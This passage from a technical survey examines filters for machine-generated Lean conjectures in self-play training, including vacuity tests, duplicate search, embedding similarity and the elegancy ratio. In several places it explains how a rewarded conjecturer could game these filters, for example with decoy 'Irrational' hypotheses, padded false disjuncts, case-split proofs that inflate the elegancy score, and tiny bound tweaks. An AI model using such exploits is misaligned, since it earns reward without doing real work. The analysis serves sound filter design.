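Ammanamanchi and colleagues found much weaker performance on errors that had arisen in existing problem collections. They asked models about six kinds of error in 92 problems. One kind, formalization errors, included contradictory premises, mistranslated goals and wrong logical connectives. The models did worse on this category than on almost any other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.18 and GPT-5.2 had 0.15. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers do not give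 a separate score for contradictory premises.

One worked example in their prompt shows how easy it is to misjudge a contradiction. The statement assumes that real numbers *a*₀ < *a*₁ < … < *aₙ* satisfy *aₙ* = *a*₀, and the prompt labels these premises contradictory. They are contradictory for every *n* above 0, but the statement as printed also allows *n* = 0, where the list has only one number and both premises hold. A search for values that satisfy the premises could find this case immediately, but it would then accept a statement that is vacuous in every case of interest. Finding such values shows only that the hypotheses can hold in some case.

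Cost also limits this test. Mei and Douglas paid about 3.6 cents per statement for a single reading by GPT-5.5. At that price, reading the 3.6 million conjectures from Dong and Ma's run would cost about $130,000. Using Opus 4.6 to read 16 statements at a time would cost roughly $20,000, but it missed more errors when it read statements in batches.

A model's opinion is more reliable if the model has to supply something that Lean can check, such as a proof of `False` or values that satisfy the hypotheses. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a similar procedure. A reviewer called the refuter starts by assuming that a proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrongly scoped, and looks for extreme cases and missing conditions. The refuter writes each objection as Lean code where possible, and a coordinating program runs that code before anyone changes the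 statement. The project warns that failing to find a counterexample is not evidence that the statement is true.

### Theorems of non-existence

Hypothesis rejection discards genuine theorems whose conclusion is that their hypotheses cannot all hold. Fermat's Last Theorem is one example. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public list of hard problems for provers, contains another. In 2013 John Pardon proved that the *p*-adic integers cannot act continuously and faithfully on a connected three-dimensional manifold. The Lean statement assumes such an action on such a manifold and concludes `False`.

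For this statement, the prover has to prove the theorem itself during hypothesis rejection. The filter therefore discards the theorem if the prover is strong enough to prove it and keeps it otherwise. A filter that requires a witness always discards the theorem, because no witness exists. A language model prompted to look for contradictions may also flag the theorem, because its hypotheses do conflict.

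Whether the opaque-goal check flags a theorem with contradictory hypotheses depends on how the proof ends. Tactics such as `omega` and `contradiction` can prove any goal once the hypotheses conflict, so a proof that ends with one of them still compiles with `VacQ` as the goal, and the check flags the theorem. If the last step instead supplies a proof of `False` directly, it doesn't match `VacQ`, and the check passes the theorem.

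The way a theorem is stated also affects whether it passes the test. The leaderboard also includes the theorem that a fractal called the Mandelbar set is not path-connected, which means that some pairs of its points cannot be joined by a continuous path within the set. The Lean statement negates the claim of path-connectedness and has no hypotheses, so hypothesis rejection has nothing to refute. The same theorem would fail the test if it were stated with path-connectedness as a hypothesis and `False` as the conclusion.

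Replacing the conclusion with `False` removes this dependence. The filter makes this change to a conjecture with contradictory hypotheses and keeps it as a candidate instead of discarding it. Pardon's theorem stays as it is, and `hidden` becomes the standard inequality that its proof uses.

Replacing the conclusion with `False` also exposes some duplicates. A conjecturer can attach any number of conclusions to one set of contradictory hypotheses, and each result looks like a new conjecture until the replacement makes them all the same statement. The replacement is safe only if further tests follow, because if a filter exempted every statement that concludes `False`, the conjecturer could earn reward for any contradiction by writing that conclusion itself.

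### Two contradictions in published formalizations

The CombiBench and Fresnel statements described earlier show how the tests perform on real errors. Both came from faulty translations of existing mathematics, not from a trained conjecturer.

The CombiBench statement translates problem C6 from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It assumes that no natural number below *N* is a period of an infinite word, although 0 is always a period. Only two of its hypotheses are needed for the contradiction, and a simplified version is:

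```
example (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (hN : 2 < N)
    (hmin : ∀ M : ℕ, M < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W M) :
    False :=
  hmin 0 (by omega) (by simp [Function.Periodic])
```

The word `W` assigns one of two letters to every integer. The proof applies the minimality condition to *M* = 0, which `omega` confirms is below *N*. The condition then requires *W*(*z* + 0) to differ from *W*(*z*) for some *z*, and `simp` refutes this by removing the 0.

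A prover that tries *M* = 0 can therefore detect the fault by hypothesis rejection. The opaque goal would also expose it in the model-written proof that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print, because that proof derives `False` before it reaches the conclusion. Random search does not help, since `plausible` cannot verify a condition on every position of an infinite word. The audit's quick check is also unlikely to find the contradiction, because neither `omega` nor `simp` is designed to choose a value for *M*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that finding such faults requires careful human review or an attempt to write a proof. Requiring *M* to be positive fixes the fault.

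The Fresnel statement, numbered 7.13.5 in the reference work, passed a back-translation review, which is designed to catch mistranslations. One language model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing any comments in the code, and a second model compares the English version with the original. This can reveal a changed condition, but the second model judged the Fresnel statement faithful even though the Lean version orders the zeros by real part and the original orders them by absolute value.

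The conflict comes from the mirror images of the zeros, which have the real and imaginary parts swapped. For example, the reference work's own formulas place the hundredth zero near 20 + 0.066*i*, so its mirror image is near 0.066 + 20*i*.

Lean accepted a proof of the statement, and Mei and Douglas found the conflict only when they reviewed that proof. They then added the vacuity check, which flags the statement. Because this case prompted them to add the check, flagging it is not independent evidence that the check would find other contradictions. In a set of 17 past errors of all kinds from their project, the check flagged one, while back-translation flagged 13.

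Restoring the reference work's ordering would not be enough to repair the statement. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so no list ordered by strictly increasing absolute value can contain all the zeros in this region. If the list allowed ties, the hypotheses could hold, but the conclusion would be false, because the formula for the real parts does not fit the mirror images. A sound version has to include only one zero from each pair, for example the one with the larger real part.

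## How trivial statements and duplicates are detected

A conjecture whose hypotheses can all hold at once may still follow easily from the library or repeat an earlier conjecture. The simplest filters compare the text of two statements, and stronger ones search for a proof that connects them. Other methods measure how similar two statements or their proofs are, without proving any relation between them. In many examples below, the earlier statement is again `power_below_one`, the theorem that |*aⁿ*| < 1 if |*a*| < 1 and *n* ≠ 0.

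### Comparing statements as written

The filter that needs the least computation removes a statement if its text exactly matches an earlier one, as Dong and Ma do with their training data. Repeats can be common when a language model writes many conjectures on one topic. Das cites an experiment by Chuharski and colleagues in which several models wrote 792 conjectures about soluble groups, a class of algebraic structures, and only a little over half were unique. But this filter misses any repeat whose text differs even by a space, so it doesn't catch the theorem `renamed`, which changes only the variable names.

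Dong and Ma used a different rule to clean LeanWorkbook. The dataset contained about 140,000 pairs, each with a problem in ordinary language and a formal translation, and they kept only one translation of each problem. This rule doesn't remove problems that have the same content in different words.

A better comparison uses the form in which Lean stores a statement. In that form, which ignores the names of variables, `renamed` and `power_below_one` are the same expression. Differences in spacing and optional brackets also disappear. Swapping the two hypotheses is enough to escape:

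```
theorem swapped (a : ℝ) (n : ℕ) (hn : n ≠ 0) (ha : |a| < 1) :
    |a ^ n| < 1 := power_below_one a n ha hn
```

Lean also has a built-in test, `isDefEq`, for whether two expressions are equal once their definitions are unfolded. It treats 1 > |*aⁿ*| and |*aⁿ*| < 1 as the same claim, because Lean defines "greater than" through "less than". Porto proposes adding this test to his novelty checker, which currently misses such matches. `isDefEq` would not catch `swapped`, because it compares the hypotheses in order.

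### Library search with `exact?`

The tactic `exact?` searches for a known theorem that proves the new statement. Suppose that `power_below_one` is in the library and `exact?` has to prove `swapped`. Trying every theorem in Mathlib would be slow, so the tactic looks up the goal in an index that sorts theorems by the form of their conclusions. Lean's documentation calls this index a lazy discrimination tree. For the goal |*aⁿ*| < 1, it returns theorems whose conclusions could take that form, including `power_below_one`.

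Lean then matches the theorem's variables with those of the goal, which leaves the theorem's conditions, |*a*| < 1 and *n* ≠ 0, as new goals. According to Lean's documentation, `exact?` passes them to the procedure `solveByElim`. This procedure tries to apply facts from the local context, mainly the hypotheses of the statement, and backtracks when a choice does not lead to a proof, according to Lean's description of the related tactic `solve_by_elim`. Both conditions are hypotheses of `swapped`, so the proof is complete.

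The same steps catch copies with extra hypotheses, because the search ignores the additions. The search can also use either direction of a theorem of the form "*A* if and only if *B*", as a copy of Lean's documentation from a university course shows. For example, Mathlib includes a theorem that *a*² < 1 if and only if |*a*| < 1, so `exact?` can prove in one step that |*a*| < 1 implies *a*² < 1.

The theorem `instantiated`, which sets *n* = 2, is a borderline case. Matching it with `power_below_one` leaves the condition 2 ≠ 0, which is not one of the hypotheses. If the search cannot prove that condition, the filter misses the restatement, because `exact?` has to close the goal completely, unlike the related tactic `apply?`, which may leave conditions open. Newer versions of the library search can pass a remaining condition to `grind`, a more powerful automatic tactic, which should prove that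 2 ≠ 0.

A rewording that needs two library theorems can go undetected. The theorem `weakened` concludes that |*aⁿ*| ≤ 1. The index does not return `power_below_one` for this goal, because that theorem's conclusion uses < instead of ≤. The index does return the fact that *x* < *y* implies *x* ≤ *y*, and applying it leaves the goal |*aⁿ*| < 1, which is exactly what `power_below_one` states. But `solveByElim` works with local facts and does not search the library again, so it never tries `power_below_one`. Searching the library at both steps would take far more computation, because Mathlib's 285,000 theorems form about 81 billion ordered pairs.

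The search can fail even when one theorem is enough. In *exact?*, a discussion among Lean users, Bolton Bailey (2023) gave an example about a polynomial of degree 0, which equals its constant term. One library theorem proved the goal when he cited it by name, but `exact?` did not find it. The tactic has since changed, so the example does not show how often current versions fail.

These misses also affect experiments that use `exact?` to recognize a known result. Kasaura and colleagues used it to check whether a run had found its target theorem, so a run that proved the target in a form two proof steps away from it would have counted as a failure.

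### Automatic tactics

Tactics such as `aesop` can chain many steps, but they use a selected set of rules instead of the whole library. `aesop` applies its rules to a goal, keeps track of the goals that remain, and works on the most promising one first. It complements `exact?`, which can use any theorem in the library but can apply only one.

Besides `simp`, `omega` and `aesop`, Porto runs three other tactics: `decide`, which settles claims that Lean can check by finite computation, `norm_num`, which calculates with explicit numbers, and `tauto`, which handles the logic of "and", "or" and "not". `aesop` runs last because its search takes the most computation. The program stops as soon as one tactic succeeds, so it spends the most time on statements that none of them can prove, up to 80 seconds each. At that rate, checking 3.6 million conjectures, the number in Dong and Ma's Lean run, would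 take about nine years on one processor or a little over three days on a thousand. The program also has to keep Mathlib loaded, because reloading it for each tactic would take longer than the search.

If these tactics cannot prove a theorem, they usually cannot prove a restatement of it either. For example, the six tactics fail to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so they should also fail to prove that the first *n* + 1 odd numbers add up to (*n* + 1)². If the original theorem is in the library, `exact?` can prove this restatement immediately by replacing *n* with *n* + 1.

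Exceptions to a filter can create new gaps. Porto's rule that switches off `norm_num` for statements about irrationality applies to any statement that contains the word "Irrational", whatever it claims:

```
theorem prime_with_decoy (h : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2)) :
    Nat.Prime 1000003 := by
  norm_num
```

The hypothesis is true but irrelevant. `norm_num` can check that 1,000,003 is prime, but the rule prevents it from running, and the other five tactics are unlikely to succeed. No one has reported a conjecturer that exploits this rule, but one rewarded for passing the filter would gain from adding the word, even if it first did so by chance.

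### What two filters removed from 12,289 conjectures

*LeanConjecturer* gives the clearest count of how many statements `exact?` and `aesop` remove. Its pipeline used OpenAI's o3, without training it, to write variations on theorems in 40 Mathlib files. Each file went through up to 15 rounds, and the new statements from each round were the source for the next.

| Stage | Conjectures left | Removed at this stage |
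|---|---|---|
| Generated by o3 | 12,289 | |
| Well-formed in Lean | 10,950 | 1,339 (10.9%) |
| Not closed by `exact?` | 4,130 | 6,820 (62.3%) |
| Also not closed by `aesop` | 3,776 | 354 (8.6%) |

Library search (`exact?`) thus removed 62% of the well-formed statements, and `aesop` removed less than 9% of the rest. The second figure does not show how many statements `aesop` could prove on its own, because `aesop` might also prove many of those that `exact?` had already removed.

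The 62% includes copies of the model's earlier conjectures as well as consequences of Mathlib, because the pipeline added each accepted conjecture to the context that `exact?` could search. *LeanConjecturer* does not give separate counts for each. The prompt also made restatements likely by requesting as many theorems as possible that were similar to the originals, with slight variations. The model generated 412 conjectures from one Mathlib file with a single theorem, of which 392 were well-formed and 108 passed both filters.

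The model received no reward for its statements, so these figures are a base rate for a prompted model and do not measure the effect of training.

The filter can also remove a sound conjecture, because the pipeline adds unproved conjectures to the search context. If an early conjecture falsely claims that every set is open, `exact?` can use it to prove that a particular set is open, even if a proof without it would be interesting.

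A statement can survive both filters and still be false. False statements have no proof from Mathlib, so they normally pass any filter that removes statements by proving them. If one in five of the well-formed conjectures (2,190) had been false and all of these had passed, false statements would make up 58% of the 3,776 survivors.

A test on 192 generated conjectures about topology suggests that many were false or too hard. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempted each conjecture 128 times and proved 47, with an average success rate of 38% on those 47. After 34 passes of training on these and similar conjectures, the number proved had risen only to 50, but the average success rate on the proved conjectures had risen to 83%. The failed attempts on the other 142 do not show whether they were false or only difficult.

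Several of the proved conjectures restate one another. Two of them concern the interior of a set *A*, which is the largest open set inside it, and the closure, which is the smallest closed set containing it:

- closure(interior(*A*)) ⊆ closure(*A*)
- closure(interior(*A*)) ⊆ closure(closure(*A*))

Taking the closure twice gives the same set as taking it once, so the two statements are equivalent. Deriving one from the other requires both this fact and the old theorem, so `exact?` can miss this kind of two-step rewording.

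Unnecessary hypotheses make another pair of duplicates hard to detect. For every set *S*, the interior of *S* lies inside the interior of its closure. One generated theorem states this for *S* = *A*, but assumes that *A* is semi-open. Another states it for *S* = *A* ∪ *B*, but assumes that *A* and *B* are both pre-open. Neither proof needs these assumptions. But to prove the second theorem from the first, `exact?` must show that *A* ∪ *B* is semi-open, which the second theorem doesn't assume. The published list doesn't show which filters these theorems passed, because *LeanConjecturer* also kept some theorems for training that `aesop` could prove.

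### How formalization changes the verdict

The same mathematical fact can pass or fail a tactic test depending on its definitions. Porto tested the theorem that a connected graph without cycles is a tree. In one run, the formal version defined a tree as a graph that is connected and has no cycles. The theorem then had the same logical form as this example, and `tauto` proved it:

```
example (Connected Acyclic : Prop)
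    (h₁ : Connected) (h₂ : Acyclic) :
    Connected ∧ Acyclic := by
  tauto
```

A later run used a different formal version, and none of the six tactics succeeded. A definition can include much of what a theorem states. If a tree is instead defined as a graph in which exactly one path joins any two points, proving the same theorem requires an argument about paths.

A faulty definition can make the formal version of a research result trivial. Porto found that one model-written translation of a paper on percolation, the study of random connections in a network, defined the event in question as the set of all outcomes. That event has probability 1 whatever the paper proved. Lean accepted the file because the definitions were consistent. A triviality filter might correctly reject this formal statement, but its verdict would be wrong for the original theorem. In self-play, the formal statement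 is what matters, so this error affects the training data only if a person or another model judges the statement by an informal description.

Porto's main test of the triviality filter used 24 theorems. The tactics proved 6 and failed on 18. He had a definite expectation for 22 of the theorems, and the filter matched it every time. He reports the result as 22 correct out of 24, or 91.7%, because he includes the other two theorems in the total even though they had no right answer. One was a fact about even numbers that a language model wrote when asked for an original theorem, and the other was the reworded tautology about *n* + 0 described earlier.

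This is a small test, and Porto wrote the problems himself. Only four of the 22 were supposed to be trivial. Even if they were a random sample of trivial statements, detecting all four would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 53%. The 18 counted as non-trivial include "*n* is even if and only if 2 divides *n*", which Mathlib already contains. `exact?` can prove it in one step, but the six tactics did not prove it.

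The test is weak evidence of how well the program recognizes known theorems. Before trying `exact?`, the program sends the statement to a search engine for Mathlib and counts the first result as a match without checking how similar it is to the statement. All 18 theorems that reached this stage were in Mathlib, and the program reported a match for each, but it would have done so for any query that returned a usable result. It runs `exact?` only when the search finds nothing, so `exact?` never ran in this test.

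A search for duplicates also misses any result that isn't in its library. Porto examined papers withdrawn because someone else had already proved the result. Twelve withdrawal notices named the earlier work, and none of those earlier works appeared in the two indexes of published theorems that the program searches. Many were older than online preprints. A training loop can detect copies of its own output by storing every conjecture it generates, but this doesn't help it detect known theorems that are missing from Mathlib.

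### Proving the new statement from an old one

A more direct test adds the old statement to the hypotheses and asks an automatic tactic or a prover for the new one. For `weakened`, the task becomes:

```
example
    (old : ∀ (a : ℝ) (n : ℕ), |a| < 1 → n ≠ 0 → |a ^ n| < 1)
    (a : ℝ) (n : ℕ) (ha : |a| < 1) (hn : n ≠ 0) :
    |a ^ n| ≤ 1 := by
  exact le_of_lt (old a n ha hn)
```

Even `exact?` should now succeed. It finds the library fact `le_of_lt`, which turns "less than" into "at most", and `solveByElim` can then prove the remaining goal from `old`, because the old theorem is now a local fact.

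The test also needs a control run without `old` to separate restatements from trivial statements. Checking whether the proof cites `old` is less reliable, because a proof can cite a fact it doesn't need.

One conjecture published from Dong and Ma's run is a restatement that can escape detection. It replaces the constant √5/4 in an infinite sum with a variable *a*. A person sees the connection at once, but a short search has to find the right multiplier and move it through the sum. A strong prover could do this with more computation.

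The number of comparisons is a larger problem. Testing every pair among 3.6 million conjectures would take about 6.5 trillion searches. Dong and Ma's equivalence check in Isabelle avoids this by comparing each conjecture only with the seed theorem in its prompt. It can therefore miss duplicates among conjectures with different seeds.

Automated theorem provers have long used a cheaper test called subsumption to discard redundant statements. It treats each statement as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. For example, "if *a* divides *b*, then *a* divides *bc*" becomes:

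*a* does not divide *b*, or *a* divides *bc*

An old statement subsumes a new one if, after replacing the old variables, every alternative in the old list also appears in the new one. Replacing *a* with 3, *b* with *m* and *c* with *k* shows that the statement above subsumes:

3 does not divide *m*, or *m* ≤ 10, or 3 divides *mk*, or *k* is even

This is the list form of "if 3 divides *m* and *m* > 10, then 3 divides *mk* or *k* is even". The test therefore removes instances even when they have extra hypotheses and conclusions joined by "or". It misses the same statement written with *km* in place of *mk*, because it matches symbols without accounting for the commutativity of multiplication.

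QuickSpec, a program that looks for equations satisfied by the functions in a piece of software, tests possible equations on random inputs and then discards those it can derive from equations it has already kept. After keeping *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* and *x* + 0 = *x*, for example, it can discard 0 + *x* = *x*. QuickSpec considers simpler equations first, so it usually finds a short general law before its instances. A conjecturer has no such order, and if it writes an instance in one round and the general theorem in a later one, a filter that checks only new statements keeps both.

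### Requiring a sharper bound

A system can reject some weak conjectures without any proof search. Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz developed from the 1980s onwards, proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. Its Dalmatian heuristic accepts a new bound only if, for at least one graph in the program's collection, the bound is sharper than every previously accepted bound on the same quantity.

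The rule would reject one of Dong and Ma's published conjectures, that (1 + *x*)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + *xⁿ* for *x* between 0 and 1, if the collection already contained (1 + *x*)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + 2*nx*, a consequence of Bernoulli's inequality. When *x* = 1/2 and *n* = 2, the left side is about 5.06, the old bound is 3 and the new one is 1.25. The new bound is never sharper in this range, so the rule would reject the conjecture whatever test values it used. The rule would also reject their conjecture that a certain remainder is at most 1, because the seed theorem already shows that the remainder is 0.

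A conjecturer could still satisfy the rule with tiny improvements. For example, the bound 1 + 2*nx* + *x*²/1000 is true and slightly sharper whenever *x* > 0. Replacing 1000 with 999, then 998, and so on produces a long series of acceptable conjectures based on the same idea. Requiring a minimum improvement would shorten the series. The rule also applies only when many conjectures bound the same quantity, which is common among inequalities but not in most of Mathlib.

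### Embedding similarity

An embedding represents a statement as a list of numbers, and similar statements should have similar lists. The usual measure for two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the embeddings' magnitudes. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction. Dong and Ma use embeddings to weight conjectures, not to reject duplicates. They compute each embedding by averaging the last layer of the model they are training over the statement, and they expect statements with similar proof techniques to be close together.

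Embeddings can detect a reworded duplicate even when a short proof search fails to connect it to the original. But they can also place contradictory claims close together, such as |*aⁿ*| < 1 and |*aⁿ*| > 1, which differ by one symbol. A comparison based on wording may also miss the connection between two forms of the Riemann Hypothesis, one about zeros and the other about primes.

Porto uses embeddings only to make a shortlist. Results from the literature with a similarity of at least 0.40 to the new statement go through further checks, and then a language model judges how they are related to it. He also tested text similarity without the rest of the program, on 37 papers. The scores did not distinguish papers withdrawn as duplicates from other papers (*p* = 0.854), but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. An earlier version of the test had seemed to work, but only because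 the index contained the papers being tested and many of them matched themselves.

*R-Diverse* (2026) addresses a similar problem in self-play outside formal proof, where a model can write questions that look different but require the same reasoning.

### A benchmark for non-triviality

Das instead uses embeddings to score how non-trivial a conjecture is. The benchmark uses conjectures in ordinary mathematical language and does not involve Lean. It starts from 18 well-known problems about prime numbers. Das used the literature to give each problem six scores from 1 to 10, which cover equivalent forms and consequences, the strength of the axioms and methods a proof would need, related results, how easily a computer can check cases, results that assume the conjecture, and links to other hard problems.

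If *θ* is the list of six scores, *μ* the average list and *Σ* the table of how the scores vary together, the benchmark computes the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*d*² = (*θ* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*θ* − *μ*)

The benchmark estimates a new conjecture's six scores as a weighted average of the scores of 18 reference problems, giving the most similar problems most of the weight. It then measures how unusual the conjecture's scores are compared with those of the reference problems. The final score is the share of reference problems whose scores are no further from the average than the conjecture's.

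The score is unsuitable for filtering out trivial statements because it measures how unusual a conjecture's profile is, not how difficult the conjecture is. The Riemann Hypothesis scores 1 by construction. Chowla's conjecture, which Das says is widely regarded as harder and deeper, scores 0 because its profile is close to the average. A generated inequality that Das proves with a short elementary argument also scores 0. Das states that a low score does not mean a conjecture is trivial, and that the benchmark deliberately does not measure provability.

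All 78 generated conjectures scored below 0.28. Das acknowledges that a conjecture with an extreme profile would score too low, because averaging keeps the estimated profiles within the range of the reference problems.

A false conjecture can also score well. Let π₂(*x*) be the number of primes *p* up to *x* for which *p* + 2 is also prime, and let *Q* be a product of different primes, including 2 and 3. For each remainder *r* on division by *Q* such that neither *r* nor *r* + 2 shares a factor with *Q*, count the primes up to *x* with remainder *r* and those with remainder *r* + 2, and take the smaller count. The sum of these smaller counts is *B*_Q(*x*). One generated conjecture claims that for every such *Q* and every *x* ≥ 7:

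π₂(*x*) ≤ *B*_Q(*x*) + 2

Das checked this conjecture for *Q* = 30 and *Q* = 210, with *x* up to a million, and does not believe it is false. But it fails when *Q* = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 and *x* = 11. Every prime up to 11 then divides *Q*, so none of them is counted and *B*_Q(11) = 0. Three primes up to 11 (3, 5 and 11) are two less than another prime, so the conjecture would require 3 ≤ 2. It scores 0.17 on the benchmark, compared with 0.06 for the twin prime conjecture, a famous open problem.

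### Overlap between the premises of proofs

Two statements may look different but have proofs that use the same facts. Porto measures this with the Jaccard distance. If *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) are the sets of theorems and definitions that two proofs use, the distance is:

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − |*P*(*A*) ∩ *P*(*B*)| / |*P*(*A*) ∪ *P*(*B*)|

The program first removes basic facts that belong to Lean itself and premises that appear in the statement. It then divides the number of remaining premises the two proofs share by the number used in at least one of them, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a distance. The distance is 0 if the proofs use the same premises and 1 if they share none. The program treats two proofs as different if the distance exceeds 0.5.

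The proof of `power_below_one` uses three facts: `abs_pow`, `pow_lt_one₀` and `abs_nonneg`. If a prover proves `weakened` by repeating that argument and adding `le_of_lt`, the two proofs share three of four premises, so the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 and the method detects the overlap. If the prover instead cites `power_below_one` and adds `le_of_lt`, the proofs share no premises and the distance is 1, even though the second proof depends directly on the old theorem. To avoid this, the program could replace each cited theorem with the premises of its own proof, or treat a short proof that cites an earlier conjecture as a likely restatement.

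Porto tested the distance on five pairs of proofs that he had labelled beforehand, and the results matched all five labels. Two different proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 premises, which gives a distance of 0.72. Two proofs of the formula for the sum of the first *n* numbers shared none. A proof compared with itself had a distance of 0, and proofs of unrelated theorems had a distance of 1.

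In the remaining pair, both proofs that there are infinitely many primes reduced to the same Mathlib lemma. After filtering, the proofs used only two distinct premises and shared one, so the distance was exactly 0.5. One more premise in either proof would have changed the classification. The only other pair that constrains the cut-off is the one about √2, which any value below 0.72 would classify correctly. Porto therefore treats the 0.5 cut-off as a design choice that still needs calibration. He did not apply the distance to research papers, because his program translated only their statements and had no Lean proofs to compare.

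Similar premises also do not imply similar theorems. Hundreds of different inequalities have proofs that call `nlinarith` with a few squares as hints, so their premise sets may be almost identical. Rejecting all but one of them would remove many restatements, but also inequalities that require different squares.

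## How padded statements are detected

A padded statement passes the tests for contradictions, trivial proofs and duplicates if its hypotheses are consistent and its conclusion doesn't follow from any earlier theorem in a few steps. Designers have tried to catch such statements with simple rules about how a statement is written and with language models that judge its quality.

### Unused hypotheses

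Lean has a linter, a program that warns about suspicious code, for unused variables. It flags a hypothesis when neither the proof nor the rest of the statement uses it. In the theorem `prime_with_decoy` above, the proof that 1,000,003 is prime never uses the assumption that √2 is irrational, so the linter flags that assumption. A program can then delete it and keep the proof, which now proves a stronger theorem. Like the opaque-goal check, this check needs a finished proof, which every rewarded conjecture has.

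A warning applies to only one proof. Tactics such as `nlinarith` use any hypothesis that seems to help, so one accepted proof may use a hypothesis that another doesn't need. A program should therefore check every accepted proof here too.

The linter also treats each hypothesis as a whole, which leaves an easy way round it:

```
theorem bundled (a c : ℝ) (n : ℕ) (h : |a| < 1 ∧ c ^ 2 = 40)
    (hn : n ≠ 0) :
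    |a ^ n| < 1 := power_below_one a n h.1 hn
```

The condition on *c* is irrelevant, but the linter gives no warning because the proof uses the other half of `h`. Splitting every "and" in the hypotheses before running the linter would let it detect the unused condition.

### Long conclusions and extra alternatives

Bailey and colleagues found padding in the conclusion, where an unused-hypothesis test does not detect it. Without the Guide, conclusions grew so long that even a loose length limit would have removed many of them.

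At ordinary lengths, however, little evidence supports preferring short statements. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared Mathlib theorems that mathematicians single out with others in the same subfield. Named theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem, had the larger statement in about 65% of pairs. Theorems that a file's documentation lists among its main results had the larger statement in 50% of pairs, no different from chance. The system in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) gives its conjecturing agent a small bonus for longer statements, using length as a deliberately simple measure of complexity.

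A limit on the number of clauses in a disjunction is more specific. A disjunction such as "*A* or *B* or *C*" is never harder in principle than its easiest clause, but the prover has to find that clause. Suppose only *C* is true, and the prover picks a clause at random and proves *C* in 60% of attempts when it picks *C*. The disjunction then has a pass rate of 20%, which is inside the window that Dong and Ma reward, while the pass rate of *C* alone is far outside it. Under the graded difficulty formula, adding the two false clauses raises the expected reward from 0.40 to 0.63.

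Rejecting every conclusion that contains "or" would also reject good theorems. For example, if a prime *p* divides *ab*, then *p* divides *a* or *p* divides *b*, but neither alternative follows alone. The rule is also easy to evade, because "*A* or *B*" is equivalent to "if not *A*, then *B*". In the earlier example `one_of_four`, only the third of the four clauses can be true. If the conjecturer makes the negations of the three false clauses hypotheses, the linter flags them as unused. If it makes the negation of the true clause a hypothesis, the hypotheses contradict each other, and the tests for vacuity apply.

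A better test checks whether the proof needs the alternatives. The proof of `one_of_four` establishes the third clause directly, so a program could replace the whole conclusion with that clause and get a stronger theorem with a shorter proof. When a proof establishes different clauses in different cases, the program can delete only the clauses that no case uses.

### The elegancy filter

Dong and Ma compare the length of a statement with the length of its proof. They call the test an elegancy filter and use it to discourage artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals. It runs after the selection by pass rate and seed lemma. For each remaining conjecture *c*, it computes:

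*E*(*c*) = length of the shortest accepted proof of *c* / length of *c*

The filter then ranks the conjectures by *E* and drops the lowest 20%. The rationale is that a good theorem is short to state but takes work to prove, while a cluttered statement with a quick proof has less content than it appears to have.

The filter works as intended on a long vacuous statement with a one-line proof:

```
theorem long_vacuous (a b c : ℝ) (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 < 2 * a * b) :
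    (a + b) ^ 3 + 7 * b ^ 2 * c < 5 * c ^ 4 - a * b * c + 12 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The hypothesis says that (*a* − *b*)² is negative, so the long conclusion never matters. Now compare a statement whose alternatives cover different cases:

```
theorem case_split (n : ℕ) :
    n % 4 = 0 ∨ n ^ 2 % 8 = 4 ∨ n ^ 2 % 4 = 1 ∨ n ^ 2 % 5 = 3 := by
  have h : n % 4 = 0 ∨ n % 4 = 1 ∨ n % 4 = 2 ∨ n % 4 = 3 := by omega
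  rcases h with h | h | h | h
  · left; exact h
  · right; right; left; simp [Nat.pow_mod, h]
  · right; left
    have h₂ : n % 8 = 2 ∨ n % 8 = 6 := by omega
    rcases h₂ with h₂ | h₂ <;> simp [Nat.pow_mod, h₂]
  · right; right; left; simp [Nat.pow_mod, h]
```

The last clause is never true, because no square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5. The proof splits into cases by the remainder of *n*, and each case is a routine calculation. The table compares both statements with two earlier ones. Its character counts exclude spaces, and the comparison assumes that the printed proofs are the shortest the prover found.

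| Statement | Length | Shortest proof | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `long_vacuous` | 74 | 25 | 0.34 |
| `one_of_four` | 64 | 35 | 0.55 |
| `power_below_one` | 58 | 44 | 0.76 |
| `case_split` | 52 | 220 | 4.23 |

A cut-off of 0.6 would remove the vacuous statement and the disjunction with three dead clauses. Dead clauses lengthen the statement but hardly lengthen the proof, so the filter is well suited to detecting them. But `case_split` has by far the highest score, and any cut-off that removed it would also remove the sound lemma `power_below_one`. A conjecturer can raise *E* by writing statements that need many routine cases.

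The score also depends on which proofs the prover tends to find. A proof that handles all the cases of `case_split` with one command would be shorter, but the filter can't use it unless the prover has found it. Dong and Ma do favor shorter proofs when they train the prover. They weight a proof of length *L* by e^(−0.001*L*), so a proof 300 units longer than another counts 26% less.

Gangloff tested a similar ratio on Mathlib, using the sizes of Lean's internal expressions instead of text length. The ratio alone ranked theorems that had been singled out above others in 67% to 69% of pairs, which gives the idea behind the filter some support. But a routine computation can have a long proof, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. Training a conjecturer on the conjectures that pass the filter also creates an incentive to inflate the ratio, which Mathlib's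 contributors did not have.

Dropping a fixed share causes a separate problem. If 80% of a batch is degenerate and the filter removes only degenerate conjectures, the degenerate share of what remains is still

(0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75

If the filter removes sound conjectures by mistake, the share is higher. The filter discards a fifth of the conjectures even in a batch with no degenerate ones.

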